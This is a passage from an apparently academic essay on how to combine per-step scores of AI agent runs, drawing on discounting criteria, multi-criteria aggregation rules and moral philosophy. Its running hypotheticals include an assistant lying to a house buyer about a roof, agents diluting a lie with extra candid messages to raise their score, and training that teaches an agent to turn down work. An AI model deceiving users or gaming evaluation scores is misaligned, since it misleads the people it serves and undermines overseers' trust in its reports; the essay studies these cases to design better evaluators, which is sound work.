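where x₍₁₎ is the lowest score, x₍₂₎ the second-lowest, and so on, and u is an increasing function. When scores rise over time, this equals the ordinary discounted sum. When they fall, the weights are reversed. A society that uses this criterion therefore discounts gains to richer descendants, but if it expects climate change to leave them poorer, its discount rate becomes negative as long as u is concave, meaning that each extra unit of well-being adds no more than the one before.

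Streams like X need an extra step, because we can't list infinitely many 0s and then put the 1s after them. Zuber and Asheim take ℓ, the lowest level to which the stream keeps returning or coming arbitrarily close, and count only the periods that fall below it:

W(x) = u(ℓ) + (1 − β) × the sum of βʳ⁻¹(u(x₍ᵣ₎) − u(ℓ)) over those periods.

For X, ℓ is 0 and no period falls below it. If u(x) = x, X scores 0.

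This criterion gives up separability for a reason that many people will find plausible. Zuber and Asheim suggest that we might prefer (1, 4, 5, 5, 5, …) to (2, 2, 5, 5, 5, …) but not (1, 4, 2, 2, 2, …) to (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …). No additive rule can give both rankings, because the two comparisons differ only in the later periods, which are identical within each comparison. When later generations have 5, the first generation's sacrifice helps the other worst-off generation. When they have 2, it makes the second generation the best off of all. With β = 0.9, the criterion gives both rankings, scoring the first pair 4.51 and 4.43 and the second pair 1.9 and 2.0.

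Geir Asheim, Tapan Mitra and Bertil Tungodden (2012) keep the order of time and calculate the score recursively, from the first period's well-being and the score of everything that follows. In a well-known member of their family, *sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, the first period counts only if it is worse off than the future:

- If u(x₁) is at most W(x₂, x₃, …), then W(x) = (1 − β)u(x₁) + βW(x₂, x₃, …).
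- Otherwise W(x) = W(x₂, x₃, …).

To score X with this rule, we start from the drained aquifer, which is worth 0, and work backward. The tenth period is better off than what follows, so it adds nothing, and neither do the nine before it, so X also scores 0. The rule is not fully impartial, because the order of the scores can affect the result. Using β = 0.9 and u(x) = x again, a stream with scores of 0.5, 0, and then 1 forever gets 0.860. Swapping the first two scores lowers this to 0.855. Rank discounting gives 0.855 for both orders.

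| Criterion | X: 1 for ten periods, then 0 | Y: 0.6 forever | Z: 0 for ten periods, then 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted sum | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Chichilnisky, half weight on each term | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rank-discounted | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Sustainable discounted | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Only the discounted sum ranks draining the aquifer as the better option. But maximin, the long-run average and the last two criteria give X a zero, the same as a stream with no water at all. The people who had ten good periods therefore count for nothing. Zuber and Asheim accept this insensitivity in their criterion, which counts an improvement to a period only when finitely many other periods are worse off.

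### Postponing forever and staying poor

Chichilnisky's criterion often has no best option. Suppose the water network scores 0.6 in every period, and the agent can close it once for an overhaul. The overhaul period scores 0, and every later period scores 0.65. With β = 0.9 and half the weight on the far future, an immediate overhaul gives 0.6175, and one after ten periods gives 0.6224. Each further delay raises the score toward 0.625, because the far-future term is the same whenever the overhaul happens. But never overhauling the network gives 0.60, which is lower than the score for overhauling it at any time.

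An agent that reconsiders at every step will therefore keep postponing the overhaul and never do it. This *time inconsistency* is a general problem for the criterion. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) points out that successive decision-makers who use the criterion will not agree on the best plan.

Chichilnisky addresses the missing optimum with a model in which people live off a renewable resource. In this model, a best plan exists if and only if the discount rate falls toward zero over time. That plan approaches what she calls the *green golden rule*, the highest level of well-being the resource can support forever. She also cites tentative evidence that people discount this way, at 15% or more for periods of up to about five years but around 2% for a hundred years.

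A falling discount rate also gets the overhaul done. If we weight the periods 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the best plan is to do the overhaul in the twenty-fifth period. But the weights must stay fixed to the calendar. If the agent starts again with a weight of 1 whenever it reconsiders, it faces the same choice in the twenty-fifth period as in the first, and puts the overhaul off again.

Chichilnisky (2009) later offered an existence theorem for best plans under her criterion, and in *Avoiding extinction* (2009) she argued that using it is equivalent to maximising a discounted sum under a long-run survival constraint. A constraint is easier to build into an agent than a term for the infinite future. But the designer would also have to set a deadline for overhauling the pipes, because an overhaul at any date satisfies a long-run requirement.

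Maximin has a different problem. It can lock in poverty, as Solow acknowledged. Suppose a generation at 0.2 could make an investment that lowered its own score to 0.19 but raised every later generation's to 1. Maximin forbids the investment because it lowers the worst score. If the next generation also starts at 0.2, it faces the same choice, and maximin forbids the investment again.

The discounted sum and the rank-discounted criterion both score the investment at 0.92 and staying poor at 0.20. An undiscounted sum of well-being would also favour the investment, but it would allow much larger sacrifices. Zuber and Asheim report James Mirrlees's finding that such a sum could require present generations to save up to half their income for people who will be richer anyway. Rank discounting limits these sacrifices without favouring any date, so it is the most attractive of these criteria for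 someone who thinks no stage should be sacrificed. Its weakness is that it too can be time-inconsistent, although this causes no trouble in the two growth models that Zuber and Asheim examine.

### The state the agent leaves behind

The impossibility results do not apply to a run with a fixed, finite number of steps. Rank discounting still works for such a run, where it becomes an ordered weighted average. If we divide by the sum of the weights, the result approaches the plain average as β approaches 1 and the minimum as β approaches 0. In the house sale, trajectory B, with its one lie, scores higher than the uniformly guarded trajectory A when β is above about 0.83, and lower when β is below that.

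The score needs a new term to account for the far future. An evaluator who sees only the first ten periods of X and Y will prefer X whether it uses the sum, the average or the minimum, since X scores 1 in every one of those periods. Training on such scores could teach the agent to drain the aquifer. In Chichilnisky's resource model, the best plan for a fixed number of equally weighted years ends with the stock at zero. Similarly, an agent judged on fifty steps has no reason to preserve anything that will matter only at step fifty-one.

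For finite streams, Chichilnisky suggests weights that decline over time, plus some extra weight for the last generation. Because an agent's last step is often trivial, the extra weight should go to the state the agent leaves behind:

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + k·F(sₙ),

where F(sₙ) measures how well things can go from the final state sₙ, and k sets the weight of that measure.

F has to include what remains on the last day as well as how well people are doing. Chichilnisky reports Geoffrey Heal's result that, for a nonrenewable resource, adding a far-future term to the discounted sum changes nothing, because the highest consumption people can sustain forever is zero. People leave some of the resource unused only if the remaining stock has value in itself. For the water agent, F should therefore depend on the level of the aquifer.

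For honesty, F could measure how accurate the buyer's beliefs about the house are when the correspondence ends. If every step is weighted equally, k = 0.5, and F is 1 for a correctly informed buyer and 0 for one misled about the roof, trajectory C scores 4.10 when the assistant admits its lie about the roof and 3.60 when it never does. A separate credit for repair gave the same result, but that credit had to be small enough to avoid rewarding a lie followed by a confession. The end-state term needs no such limit, because an assistant that tells the truth from the start also leaves the buyer correctly informed, and scores 5.0 with five messages at 0.9.

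A score for the end state can't replace the step scores. A town may have full tanks at the end of the run after going without water for a month, and a buyer may have spent money because of a lie before it was corrected. Montes and Sierra's method would miss both harms because it scores only the last state.

Adding the two can count the same thing twice. If step scores measure improvement, as Barez and Torr's do, their sum is already the final level minus the starting level, and adding the final level again doubles its weight. If the scores instead measure how good each state is, F should cover only the time after the run. For the first ten periods of Y, the discounted step scores come to 0.39. The future from that point is worth 0.6, which adds 0.21 when weighted by 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35). The total is 0.60, the same as for the endless stream, so nothing is counted twice.

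It is harder to tell when a step score already includes a lasting harm. Suppose an evaluator gives the lie about the roof a score of 0 partly because the buyer will go on believing it. A low F for the buyer's false belief then penalises that harm again. To check, the evaluator can imagine that a surveyor tells the buyer the truth just after the last message. If that would raise the score for the lie, the evaluator should remove the lasting harm from the step score and count it only in F.

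## Compromise rules from multi-criteria decision analysis

With the average, four candid messages outweigh the lie in trajectory B, and with the minimum they don't count. There are rules between these two in *multi-criteria decision analysis*, the study of how to choose between options scored on several criteria. For example, a buyer might score each house for price, condition and location, and then need to combine the three scores. We can apply the same rules to an agent's run by treating each step as a criterion.

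In *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions* (1989), the economist Itzhak Gilboa gives a formal reason to try this. He observes that one model of choice covers several problems. In this model, an option assigns an outcome to each member of a set, and the members can be possible states of the world, people, criteria or points in time. A theorem about one of these therefore applies to the others, though assumptions that are reasonable for criteria may not be reasonable for points in time.

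### Weighted means and power means

The weighted mean is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights add up to one and express each criterion's importance. If the roof message has weight w, B scores 0.9(1 − w), which drops below A's 0.65 once w exceeds about 0.28. With a weight of 0.4 on the roof message, B scores 0.54. C also scores 0.54, because the weight depends on the message's subject, not its position.

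The power mean changes the scale instead of the weights:

((x₁ᵅ + … + xₙᵅ)/n)^(1/α).

With α = 1 this is the average. Lowering α moves the result toward the minimum, and raising it moves the result toward the maximum. A and D score 0.65 and 0.50 for every α, because any mean of equal scores is that same score. B and C score 0.58 with α = ½, and A scores higher than both when α is below about 0.69.

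For runs of equal length, ranking by a power mean with positive α is the same as ranking by the sum of xᵅ, so the rule is additive and keeps separability. It suits someone who accepts the argument for adding but thinks low scores should hurt more. But it needs a scale with a meaningful zero. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) reports a theorem that the plain average is the only mean in a broad family, which includes the power means, that stays consistent when both the unit and the zero of the scale change. The other power means allow only a change of unit. On a scale from −1 to +1, B's last score is negative, so it has no real square root.

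Scores near zero are also a problem, because small differences between them can change the result substantially. The geometric mean, which is the limit as α approaches 0, gives B a score of 0.50 if the lie scores 0.05, but 0.37 if the lie scores 0.01. Few judges could say whether a lie deserves 0.05 or 0.01.

### Ordered weighted averages

Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, attached the weights to ranks. We sort the scores from worst to best, write x₍₁₎ for the lowest, and compute

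w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎.

With weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, A scores 0.65. In B, the lie gets the weight of 0.5 and the four candid messages share the remaining 0.5, so B scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. C also scores 0.45, because sorting discards the order of the messages.

With these weights, good steps count a little. B still ranks below A, but it ranks above five messages that each score 0.4, whereas the minimum would rank B below them. Raising the lie's score by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the total, and raising the best message's score by 0.1 adds 0.01. The rule is also continuous, unlike leximin, so a tiny drop in the worst score can't cancel a large gain elsewhere. It gives the same ranking on the scale from −1 to +1. However, it isn't separable, because the weight of a step depends on how the other steps scored.

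Yager's measure of how close such a rule comes to the maximum is its *orness*:

(0·w₁ + 1·w₂ + 2·w₃ + … + (n − 1)·wₙ)/(n − 1).

The minimum has orness 0, the average 0.5 and the maximum 1. The weights above have orness 0.275, but other weights can have the same orness. O'Hagan's method, which *A Distance Measure for Random Permutation Set* (2025) describes, chooses the most even weights for a given orness, as measured by entropy. For 0.275 these are about 0.43, 0.26, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.06, and B then scores 0.52. Each weight is about 0.61 times the one before, so the weights take the same form as in the rank discounting that Zuber and Asheim proposed for weighting generations.

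### Runs of different lengths

A list of five weights says nothing about a run of fifty messages. One remedy is to define the weights by a function G, where G(r) is the total weight on the worst share r of the steps. The i-th worst of n steps then has weight G(i/n) − G((i − 1)/n). *Analyzing the activity of a person in a chat* (2015) uses a power function for this purpose, counted from the best score down. Counted from the worst score up, it becomes

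G(r) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵇ.

When b is a whole number, the score is what we would get on average if an auditor picked b messages at random, allowing repeats, and reported the lowest score among them. With b = 3, the auditor misses the lie in B with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so B scores 0.46, close to its score under the original five weights.

Ten copies of B placed end to end also score 0.46, because the share of lies is the same. Scoring noise also has less effect. In the earlier example of noisy scores, where every message deserves 0.8, the expected score falls only from 0.73 to 0.72 as the sequence grows from five messages to a hundred, far less than the expected minimum does.

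But a run with one lie among fifty messages still scores 0.85, so an assistant can dilute a lie by adding candid messages. Rank discounting ties each weight to a rank instead of a share, and with a factor of 0.9 the worst step's weight never falls below 0.1, however long the run. However, it gives longer runs lower scores even when the rate of lying is the same. An assistant that lies in one message out of five scores 0.68 over five messages and 0.31 over fifty. Shares are therefore better for measuring how an assistant typically behaves, and ranks for measuring how much wrong it did on one job.

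### The Choquet integral

Marichal points out that weighted means, including the power means, can't express interaction between criteria. The two warnings about the roof interacted, since either was enough and the second added nothing. The *Choquet integral* handles such cases by weighting every set of steps as well as each individual step.

The weight μ(S) is the score of a run that is perfect in the steps in S and worthless in all the others. The empty set has weight 0, the whole run has weight 1, and adding a step to a set never lowers its weight. For any other run, we sort the scores and build up the total in layers:

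x₍₁₎ + (x₍₂₎ − x₍₁₎)μ(A₂) + (x₍₃₎ − x₍₂₎)μ(A₃) + … + (x₍ₙ₎ − x₍ₙ₋₁₎)μ(Aₙ),

where Aᵢ contains the steps ranked i-th lowest and above. For the two warnings, we set μ({1}), μ({2}) and μ({1, 2}) all to 1, and the score becomes the higher of the two. If the assistant has to send an encrypted survey and then its password, neither is any use alone. We set μ({1}) and μ({2}) to 0, and the score becomes the lower of the two.

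The Choquet integral can also give B and C different scores. B reaches 0.9 in its first four messages and 0 in the fifth, so it scores 0.9 × μ({1, 2, 3, 4}), while C scores 0.9 × μ({2, 3, 4, 5}). If those sets have weights of 0.4 and 0.8, B scores 0.36 and C scores 0.72. Marichal reports that the ordered weighted average is the special case in which μ(S) depends only on the number of steps in S. It therefore gives B and C the same score.

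Gilboa applied the Choquet integral to time. He imagines four periods, each high (H) or low (L), and a decision maker who dislikes change and so prefers HHLL to HLHL and LLHH to LHLH. No additive rule can represent both preferences. HHLL and HLHL differ only in the middle two periods, so preferring HHLL means that H is worth more in the second period than in the third. LLHH and LHLH also differ only in those periods, but preferring LLHH means that H is worth more in the third.

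Separability therefore has to go, but Gilboa keeps a weaker version of it. Two streams that agree during some stretch of time must still compare the same way if we replace that stretch in both, provided that the periods just before and after it are the same in both streams and the replacement leaves them alone. Together with the other axioms of the Choquet model, this yields the rule

p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ + δ₂|x₂ − x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ − xₙ₋₁|,

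where a negative δ penalises change and a positive δ rewards it. Conditions on the sizes of p and δ ensure that raising a score never lowers the total.

The runs (0.9, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.9) contain two lies each, and the ordered weighted average gives both 0.27. With each p at 0.2 and each δ at −0.05, Gilboa's rule gives 0.45 to the run with consecutive lies and 0.36 to the other. Someone who thinks consecutive lies are worse, because they amount to a sustained deception, needs a positive δ. With each δ at 0.05, the run with consecutive lies scores 0.63 and the other scores 0.72. But the rule then rewards an assistant for being erratic, which is an odd way to express that view. The rule also counts rises and falls alike, so B and C still tie if every p is the same and every δ is the same.

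De Waegenaere and Wakker (2001) generalise Gilboa's rule by allowing interactions between periods so strong that improving one period can make the whole sequence worse. Their rule would cover the buyer who needs one warning about the roof but withdraws in alarm after two.

This flexibility requires many weights. A run of n steps has 2ⁿ − 2 sets of steps that need one, leaving out the empty set and the whole run. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) concludes that asking people for so many weights is hardly feasible. The usual simplification allows interactions only between pairs, so the score is a weighted sum of the individual scores and of the lower score in each pair. According to *RIGA* (2023), this takes (n² + n)/2 numbers. Gilboa's rule fits this form because |x − y| equals x + y minus twice the lower of the two,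 and it takes 2n − 1 numbers, one for each step and one for each pair of neighbours.

| Steps | All sets | All pairs | Neighbouring pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 210 | 39 |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,080 | 127 |

Restricting the rule to pairs excludes some reasonable rules. Bortot, Marques Pereira and Nguyen (2018) note that a symmetric rule of this kind must have evenly spaced weights, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The worst of n steps can then have a weight of at most 2/n, which is 0.1 in a run of twenty messages. A symmetric rule limited to pairs therefore cannot make the worst step dominate the score of a long run.

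### Vetoes

A Choquet integral can give one criterion a veto. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) does this by setting μ(S) to 0 for every set S that omits the criterion, so the total can never exceed the score on that criterion. Giving the roof message a veto reduces B's total to 0. If every step has a veto, the total equals the lowest step score.

*Outranking methods* also use vetoes, but they compare options in pairs and don't produce a total. In ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, one option outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough combined weight and it doesn't lose by more than a set amount on any criterion.

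Suppose each of the five messages has a weight of 0.2, outranking requires a total weight of 0.7, and any loss above 0.5 triggers a veto. B is better than A on four messages, which have a total weight of 0.8, but it loses by 0.65 on the fifth, so the veto stops it from outranking A. A is better on only one message, so it doesn't outrank B either, and the method treats the two as incomparable. If B is instead compared with a run whose five messages each score 0.3, it loses by only 0.3 on the fifth message and outranks that run. A threshold on the worst step would reject B in both cases, whereas this veto depends on the other run's scores.

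Refusing to rank A and B may be right when a person will review both, but it helps little with training, which usually needs a number. ELECTRE also assumes that the third message in one run corresponds to the third in another. B and C contain the same five messages in a different order, yet a veto stops either from outranking the other, because ELECTRE compares the lie in each with a candid message in the other. Matching messages by subject fixes this, but D's eight messages may have no counterparts.

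### Combining values and combining people

Research on value alignment already uses several of these rules, though to combine different things. *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024) uses a Choquet integral to combine the basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, security and achievement. The model accounts for how much an action promotes each value, how much the agent cares about that value, and how the values interact. If two values overlap, for instance, an action that promotes both needn't get full credit twice. The paper illustrates the model by scoring decisions in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. That game has many rounds, but the integral's weights apply to sets of values and don't specify how to combine the rounds.

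Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, combine people. They look for a consensus that minimises

(sum of wᵢ|Rᵢ[j] − R_S[j]|ᵖ over all people i and values j)^(1/p),

where Rᵢ[j] is person i's judgement about value j, R_S[j] is the consensus judgement and wᵢ is the person's influence. Mathematicians call this *ℓp-regression*. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe p = 1 as utilitarian and p = ∞ as egalitarian, because at p = ∞ the consensus minimises the disagreement of whoever is furthest from it. They apply the method to a 2020 consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality and to the European Values Study, a survey across countries.

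The exponent p behaves differently from the α of a power mean, though the two look similar. If four people with equal influence rate the importance of a value at 0.9 and a fifth rates it at 0, the consensus is the median, 0.9, when p = 1. It is the average, 0.72, when p = 2, and the midpoint, 0.45, when p = ∞. The five ratings match the honesty scores in B, but finding a compromise between people who disagree is different from judging conduct that was partly good and partly bad. An evaluator who used the utilitarian setting (p = 1) to combine steps would give B a score of 0.9 and ignore the lie, while the egalitarian setting (p = ∞) would give 0.45 instead of the minimum, 0.

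*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) calls the choice of aggregation method value-laden, since different methods favour different stakeholders and values. With several values and several steps, the order of the calculations matters too. For example, one message might score 1 for honesty and 0 for helpfulness, and the next might score the reverse. Averaging the scores within each message and then taking the lower average gives 0.5, but taking the lower score for each value and then averaging gives 0. Even when both stages use the same rule, the order can generally still change the result. Marichal reports that, among Choquet integrals, only weighted means and the minimum or maximum of a fixed group of scores always give the same answer in either order.

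### Where steps differ from criteria

Criteria don't usually cause one another. A house's location doesn't cause its price score in the way that a lie in the first message causes the later evasions that protect it. If the buyer asks about the roof three times and the assistant keeps up the lie, the scores might be 0, 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.9, but three unrelated lies could produce the same scores. A Choquet integral can treat the first three steps as overlapping, but it would do so in both runs, because its weights depend only on the steps' positions.

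Causation between steps also makes the weights hard to obtain. To find μ(S), we ask a judge about a run that is perfect in some steps and worthless in the rest. The equivalent house is easy to imagine, but such a run may be impossible. For example, an assistant can't perfectly summarize a survey in its fourth step if it failed to open the survey in its third.

The number of criteria is usually fixed before anyone scores the options, but the number of steps in a trajectory depends on where we divide it. The five messages of trajectory B could count as three steps if we group the four candid messages into two pairs, or as nine if we split each candid message in half.

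| Division of B | Average | Worst of three random steps | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 5 steps | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 9 steps | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |

A scores 0.65 however we divide it, so whether A or B has the better average depends on how we divide B. The minimum is unaffected by the division only if the scorer gives a merged step the score of its worst part. A scorer who merged the fourth and fifth messages and gave the merged step their average score would raise B's minimum from 0 to 0.45.

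Marichal's theorems show that few rules always give the same total when steps are merged. If a merged step counts as one step and is scored by the same rule, the only Choquet integrals that do so are the minimum, the maximum, the first score and the last score. If a merged step is counted once for each step it replaces, the average also does so, as do weighted averages whose weights rise or fall by a constant factor from step to step, as in discounting. No ordered weighted average strictly between the minimum and the average does so in either case.

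The function G can remove part of the problem if we measure each step's share of some quantity that doesn't depend on how we divide the run, such as the number of questions the buyer asked, instead of counting steps. We then sort the steps from worst to best and apply G to the running total of these shares. If the lie answers one question in five, its weight is G(0.2) whether the other answers fill two messages or eight. An agent in training therefore can't dilute a lie by sending more messages unless it can also get the buyer to ask more questions.

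Splitting a step into parts that deserve different scores still changes the result. An answer that is honest about the gutters and false about the roof might score 0.45 as one step, or 0.9 and 0 as two. The evaluator can't settle which is right by choosing weights, because they first have to decide on the smallest unit that can be honest or dishonest.

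## The view that the whole must be judged before its steps

We may be able to judge some values only over a whole run. An assistant that books restaurants for a group of friends can be fair or unfair over a year of dinners, but nobody could tell which from a single booking. People who take this view object to scoring each step and then combining the scores. They would judge the run first and the steps, if at all, by their place in it.

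### Organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that we can't find the value of a whole by adding up the values of its parts, and he called a whole *organic* if its value differs from that sum. In his main example, a beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and so does consciousness by itself, but being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable.

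Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes another of Moore's examples, in which someone enjoys another person's suffering. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad, so adding their values implies that the enjoyment makes things better. Most people think it makes things no better, and probably worse.

Suppose the pleasure is worth 2, the suffering −5, and the two together −6. Moore held that a part keeps its value inside a whole, so he would have to add −3 for the combination. Kant thought happiness good only in someone with a good will, so a follower of Kant could say that this pleasure is worth −1, which also gives −6. A scorer using Moore's account can judge each part alone and then add a term for the whole, but one using Kant's has to know what the pleasure is taken in before giving it a value.

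Heathwood also describes a way to keep treating the value of the whole as the sum of the values of its parts, which he credits to Michael Zimmerman. It holds that "being pleased" is too incomplete a description to have any value, and that only the fuller "being pleased that someone is suffering" has a value. Defenders of additive rules argue the same way when they say that warning a buyer who already knows about the roof is a different act from warning one who doesn't.

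Moore's examples refute the plain sum, but they don't rule out every formula for combining the values of the parts. Multiplying the value of the consciousness by the value of its object, for instance, could give a high score for seeing something beautiful and a low one for staring at a wall. To rule out every such formula, we need two wholes that differ in value although their parts, judged separately, have the same values. The agent that reads a document and then emails its contents is one example, because a leak and a harmless pair of actions can get the same two scores. Another is the two versions of trajectory C, in which the assistant either admits its lie about the roof or candidly discusses the boiler.

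### Small steps to a bad end

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes someone who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week it seems reasonable to advance. If he always does, he ends up with $10 million and pain so bad that he would give up all the money to return to 0.

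White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, sees this as an especially clear case of a common predicament, in which repeating an act does significant harm although each instance does hardly any. A drafting assistant could face the same problem if a client asked it twenty times to make a description of a roof slightly more positive. No version would be noticeably less honest than the one before, but the first would state that the roof leaks and the last that it is sound. If a scorer compared each version with the previous one, every revision would get nearly full marks, so the average and minimum scores would be high too. A scorer who compared each version with the facts would fail the last one. Step scores can therefore still catch this kind of drift if the scorer chooses the right comparison.

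The self-torturer's own preferences are harder to handle. He prefers stopping at setting 1 to stopping at 0, stopping at 2 to stopping at 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) points out that these preferences form a loop, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst. Neither step scores nor scores for whole runs can represent such preferences, because numbers can't go up a thousand times and end below where they started. If his preferences are reasonable, the most he can learn from looking at the whole series is which stopping points are acceptable.

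An additive theorist will say that his preferences are mistaken, because a difference he can't feel may still count. Suppose the pain at setting s is as bad as losing $12.50 × s². Then it is best to stop at 400, because each further advance adds pain that outweighs the $10,000 it brings. This answer is fairly convincing for electric current, where the harm presumably grows at every setting.

It is less convincing for vague goals. The encyclopedia describes an example from Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in which someone takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing won't prevent them from finishing, but enough seconds will. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a rational person needn't stop at any particular second, as long as they stop in time to finish the memo. Similarly, an agent told to check 200 files for errors might reasonably skip any one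 of them, but if it skips 150 it hasn't done the job. We can still judge this run with a formula that counts the files checked and applies a cut-off, but a scorer may not be able to mark the agent down for any single skipped file.

### When a step's value depends on what comes next

Professor Procrastinate has to decide whether to review a student's paper. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get an excellent job. If she declines, the student will find a less helpful reviewer and get a decent job. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no job. If she agreed, she would in fact never write it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the case to Holly Smith (1978), though Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 version is also well known.

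Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0. *Possibilists* think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. *Actualists* think she should decline, because they judge each option by what she would actually do after choosing it. So agreeing is worth 10 on the first view and 0 on the second, and examining the act in isolation can't settle which value is right.

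In reinforcement learning, actualism corresponds to the expected return of an action if the agent keeps its current policy, and possibilism corresponds to the expected return if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose an agent could move a company's records to a new database, with the same three values for finishing, not starting and stopping halfway. If it finishes half of such jobs, starting is worth 5 under its current policy, so a manager who can't improve the agent should tell it not to start. But a developer who trains the agent on that value could teach it to turn down work it might have learned to finish.

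In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter argue that the right set of options to compare depends on which question we want to answer. Procrastinate ought to agree and write the review if we compare whole courses of action, but she ought to decline if we compare only what she can do now. This commits them to denying that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

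### Maximalism

In *Opting for the Best*, the philosopher Douglas Portmore defends *maximalism*, which keeps that principle by judging the largest acts first. An act is *maximal* if no more detailed act implies it. Telling the buyer about the roof isn't maximal, because telling the buyer about the roof and then sending the repair bills is a more detailed act that implies it. Maximalists apply the test for right action only to maximal acts. A smaller act is permissible if and only if it is part of a permissible maximal act.

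*Maximalism and the structure of acts* explains that maximalism preserves a plausible principle: if an act is permissible, anything it implies should be permissible too. It would be odd to tell Procrastinate that she may agree and write the review but may not agree. Yet a test such as "has the best consequences" can give that result, since agreeing and writing the review would have the best consequences but agreeing would not. Maximalism avoids this conflict because agreeing takes its status from the larger act.

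Critics reply that judging an act by the best whole it could belong to can lead to disaster. The encyclopedia calls this the *worst outcome objection* to possibilism. Procrastinate agrees, as possibilism requires, and the student ends up with no job. Possibilists answer that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write it.

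Portmore can avoid most of the objection by limiting which courses of action count as options. The encyclopedia lists him among the *securitists*, who count a future act as an option only if the agent can ensure it by what they intend now. If Procrastinate would put off the review no matter what she resolved today, agreeing and writing it isn't one of her options, and she should decline. If a firm resolution today would get it written, she has to agree. This limit is sensible for an agent that may stop halfway through a job, but it gives less reliable agents fewer duties.

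Maximalism leaves open how to judge the whole. The test can be consequentialist or Kantian, or even the highest sum of step scores. If trajectory B had the highest sum of any trajectory open to the assistant, that last version would permit the lie about the roof. Someone who judges the whole first and also thinks the lie is wrong needs a test that includes a rule against lying. So maximalism supports the claim that we can't decide whether a step is acceptable until we know which trajectories it could be part of, but it doesn't support the broader claim that step scores are useless.

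### Taking turns

Suppose an assistant books a weekly dinner for Ana, Ben and Cara, who each like a different cuisine, so every restaurant pleases exactly one of them. We can score each dinner by its *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's satisfaction, with 1 for each person who is pleased and 0 for each who isn't. Every dinner then scores 0. After six dinners, an assistant that rotated among the three cuisines has six zeros, and so does one that always chose Ana's favourite, so any rule for combining these scores gives both assistants the same result. Scoring each dinner by the sum or the minimum of everyone's satisfaction doesn't help either, because the sum is always 1 and the minimum is always 0.

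*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to score fairness that takes the history into account. Its *fairness scheme* has three parts.

- The *status function* U takes everything that has happened so far and returns a list of numbers, one for how well each person has done.
- The *filter function* B picks out the moments at which to assess fairness.
- The *extended aggregation function* W turns the lists from those moments into a single score.

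If h₁, …, hₖ are the histories up to the chosen moments, the score is

W(U(h₁), U(h₂), …, U(hₖ)).

In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) apply the same scheme to AI systems that serve people with conflicting values. They call a system *temporally pluralistic* if it reflects different people's values at different times. In their example, an assistant books dinners for five friends. U counts how often each friend has had their preferred type of restaurant, B selects every tenth dinner for assessment, and W multiplies the counts from all the assessments.

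With Ana, Ben and Cara, the result depends heavily on when we assess.

| Whose favourite, in order | After dinner 6 only | After dinners 3 and 6 | After every dinner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben, Cara, Ana, Ben, Cara | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ana, Ana, Ben, Ben, Cara, Cara | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alamdari and colleagues call an assessment *long-term* if it is made at the end, *periodic* if it is made at regular intervals, and *anytime* if it is made after every step. A *bounded* assessment is made whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million vaccines. In the second row, long-term assessment misses that Cara went without for four dinners. Anytime assessment is too strict here, because somebody has to go second.

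One could object that a single booking can be fair if the assistant draws lots. This resembles *distributional pluralism*, which Klassen and colleagues contrast with their own proposal, where a language model gives each kind of answer as often as the population would. But if the assistant draws independently among three friends' favourites for each of six dinners, there is a 26% chance that at least one favourite never comes up. The group may still care about how the dinners turn out, even though everyone had an equal chance at each one.

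The scheme must also work when some people form a majority. In a version on a poster by Klassen and colleagues, two of three friends like one kind of food, the third likes another, and the assessment comes after every twelve dinners. If c of the first twelve dinners suit the majority, the product of the three friends' counts is c × c × (12 − c), which is highest when c is 8, so the third friend gets four dinners. Maximising the sum of the counts would give the third friend none, because each dinner for the majority pleases two people. Maximising the lowest count would give each side six.

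### Who was ahead, and when

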